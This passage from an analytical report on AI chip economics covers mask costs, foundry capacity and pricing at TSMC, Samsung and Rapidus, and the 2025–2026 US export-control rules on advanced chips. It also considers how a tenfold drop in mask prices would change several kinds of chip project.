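| Customers | A few buyers account for much of the demand | Partly |
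| Export licence | No price | No |

Software is mainly a problem for companies that sell chips, because they have to persuade other people's engineers to leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. If 1,000 customers each needed two engineer-months to switch, at $13,000 per engineer-month, they would spend a total of $26 million, about the price of a 3nm mask set, switching to a chip whose maker might not survive.

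Memory and packaging parts are harder to buy at short notice. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its memory output for 2026. DIGITIMES reports a widening shortage of substrates, the small circuit boards inside chip packages. A newcomer with a finished design and plenty of money may therefore have to wait behind customers who ordered a year earlier.

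TSMC is in a strong position to choose among its customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain see the company asserting its bargaining power more openly. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's 2nm capacity at less than 20,000 wafers a month in late 2025, with plans for 200,000 by 2028. At the 2025 capacity, a customer wanting a million large dies would have needed most of a month's output.

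Some of TSMC's rivals are trying to compete on price. Electronics360's *Japanese foundry Rapidus takes aim at TSMC* (2026) mentions an estimate of $20,000 for a 2nm wafer from Samsung, compared with a rumoured $30,000 from TSMC. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry that plans to start production in the second half of 2027, reportedly aims for about $18,460, though Rapidus says such figures don't necessarily reflect its selling price.

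Mask costs make it harder to change foundries because a design needs a new layout and a new mask set for each one. If each Samsung wafer were $10,000 cheaper and yielded as many good dies, the saving would cover a $30 million mask set after 3,000 wafers, or about 190,000 large dies. Recovering the cost of the second layout would take more wafers. A very large buyer could justify the change, but a start-up is likely to stay with its first foundry.

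### Who may use TSMC or Samsung

Export controls can prevent a company from getting its chip made even if it has the money, the design and the customers. Both TSMC and Samsung use American technology, so the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict what they ship.

The current system dates from January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip it makes at about 16nm or below is an advanced AI chip and needs a licence. BIS chose node and transistor count as its tests because a customer can easily misstate a chip's performance.

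The rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption. They could rely on the designer if BIS trusted it, confirm themselves that the packaged chip was small enough (normally fewer than 30 billion transistors), or get that confirmation from a packaging company on an approved list. The law firm WSGR notes that the foundry's own confirmation could also cover some chips without high-bandwidth memory.

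Thirty billion transistors would fill about 217 mm² at the 5nm density that Liu and colleagues assume. That many transistors is enough for a phone processor or a modest AI chip, but Taalas's HC1 already has 53 billion.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed some of these routes. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that foundries can no longer clear a chip by counting transistors if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent company, is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia that keep each design just under the limit.

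| Designer | How a foundry can overcome the presumption |
|---|---|
| On the approved list | It can rely on the designer |
| In Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries, with no Chinese parent | It can rely on the designer, which must supply information for the US government |
| In one of the five added countries | Only if BIS approves the designer |
| In China or with a Chinese parent | It can't, so it needs a licence |
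| In most other countries | It or an approved packaging company can count the transistors |

The first approved list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek and Cerebras. OpenAI wasn't on it, but its design partner Broadcom was. Companies headquartered in China can't apply, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

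For now, designers in allied countries that aren't on the list count as "authorised". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, an applicant keeps its authorised status for 180 days from its application. OpenAI waited about that long after tape-out for its first silicon, so a start-up that applied on the day of its tape-out could lose the status just as its chips arrived, if BIS hadn't decided by then.

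### What Chinese designers do instead

Several Chinese AI chip companies were still using Samsung or TSMC until the November rule, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). Samsung then told some of them it would hold back deliveries while it applied for licences. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, as Samsung customers. Nobody has confirmed how many chips are affected.

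TSMC stopped some orders at 16nm and below. It also held up shipments to some designers outside China while it checked whether they complied, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). Phone chips now need licences too. An industry source told the Financial Times that the US would probably grant the licences, but that the delay could seriously disrupt production.

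Chinese companies can try to buy American chips instead. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links this policy to a 25% tariff. According to a Caixin headline from November, the US had received applications for 3.4 million chips but approved only 879,000, many of which hadn't shipped.

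Renting chips abroad has also become harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

The remaining option is a Chinese factory. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no EUV machines and must use several optical masks for each of the finest layers. Three optical masks cost about as much as one EUV mask, so the mask set needn't be more expensive, but the extra exposures take up factory time and each one is another chance for a defect. SMIC can't fix this quickly by spending more, because ASML isn't allowed to sell EUV machines to China.

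Chinese designers have still gained a lot of market share at home. By July 2026 they had more than half of the Chinese market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). According to AdValorem, Huawei's shipments rose 86% in a year to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia's fell 44% to 678,000. Huawei did this without TSMC's newest processes, but it didn't have to compete with Nvidia's best chips, because the US doesn't allow their sale in China. Its growth therefore may not refute the claim that a competitive chip needs an advanced node.

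These figures also predate the November rule. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, is one of the four firms that make 95% of China's non-GPU accelerators, and some of its chips came from Samsung. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese chips will take 90% of the market. They could reach that share even if Chinese factories can't replace the lost foreign wafers, but the market might then be smaller.

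### If masks cost a tenth as much

The table shows what a tenfold fall in mask prices would do to five projects, using costs from earlier sections.

| Market | Project | Cost now | Cost with cheaper masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Large 3nm accelerator | $500 million | $473 million |
| Large-scale inference | Start-up's 7nm chip | $60.5 million | $51 million |
| Large-scale inference | New 120-billion-weight model wired into 16 chips | $44.3 million | $11 million |
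| Edge devices | 16nm neural-network chip | $8.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Research prototypes | Dedicated 12nm masks and 25 wafers | $4.25 million | $0.65 million |

Cheaper masks would make almost no difference in frontier training, saving only about 5% of the cost. The hardest part is getting thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks, which depends on networking and software as well as the chip. Li's headline supports this, since Nvidia still leads frontier training in China even though Chinese companies have paid to develop their own accelerators and sell them in large numbers. Google has solved the problem with its TPUs, but it has been working on them for more than a decade.

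In large-scale inference, a large company is likely to run short of electricity, memory or wafers first. A start-up may have trouble finding customers before it has trouble finding wafers. If each chip saves $5,000, cheaper masks would lower the break-even volume of the start-up's 7nm chip from about 12,100 chips to 10,200. That helps, but few start-ups would succeed or fail because of it.

Hardwired models are the exception, because each new model needs new masks. By Liu and colleagues' figures, an update would cost three quarters less. An owner could then afford to replace a large model much more often, so cheap masks could make this niche design a serious competitor to GPUs.

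**Edge devices.** Cheaper masks could bring in the most new companies here, because sales volume matters most for a cheap chip. If the maker of the 16nm chip earns $10 on each one before fixed costs, it now has to sell 860,000 to break even, but with cheaper masks it would need to sell about 350,000. Many more specialised products could reach that volume. In robotics, though, a newcomer would still have to compete with Nvidia's software.

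**Research prototypes.** Shuttle prices and dates limit researchers, as do foundries' restrictions on which processes they can use. If masks cost a tenth of what they do today, making a 25 mm² chip at 12nm with its own masks would cost about as much as making it on a shuttle does now. The team could choose the date and would get 25 whole wafers instead of a hundred dies. Shuttle prices would presumably fall too, which would help universities with very small designs. The foundry would still take about three months to make the chips.

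### Who gains when custom chips replace GPUs

A custom chip that takes work from Nvidia doesn't necessarily make the industry more open. TSMC makes Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño as well as Nvidia's GPUs, so it gets the wafer order whichever of these chips customers choose. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

Design-service companies gain more directly from custom chips, because a GPU order brings them no design work. But large customers can get some of the profit back, as Google may through its Marvell warrant, or take their next chip to another design company, as Alchip's largest customer did.

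Large cloud companies probably gain the most from custom chips, because they save on their own computing and can rent the chips to others. An AI developer can get Nvidia GPUs from dozens of cloud providers, while TPU capacity comes mostly from Google and its partners. A developer that moves its software to TPUs may get a lower price and depend less on Nvidia, but it depends more on Google, whose models may compete with its own. Anthropic supports several kinds of chip, but few small developers can afford to.

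Cheaper masks could strengthen TSMC further. If ten times as many companies could afford a 3nm chip, most of them would want wafers, packaging and engineering support from TSMC. TSMC would decide which customers got their chips on time until Samsung, Intel or Rapidus could offer a comparable process in volume.
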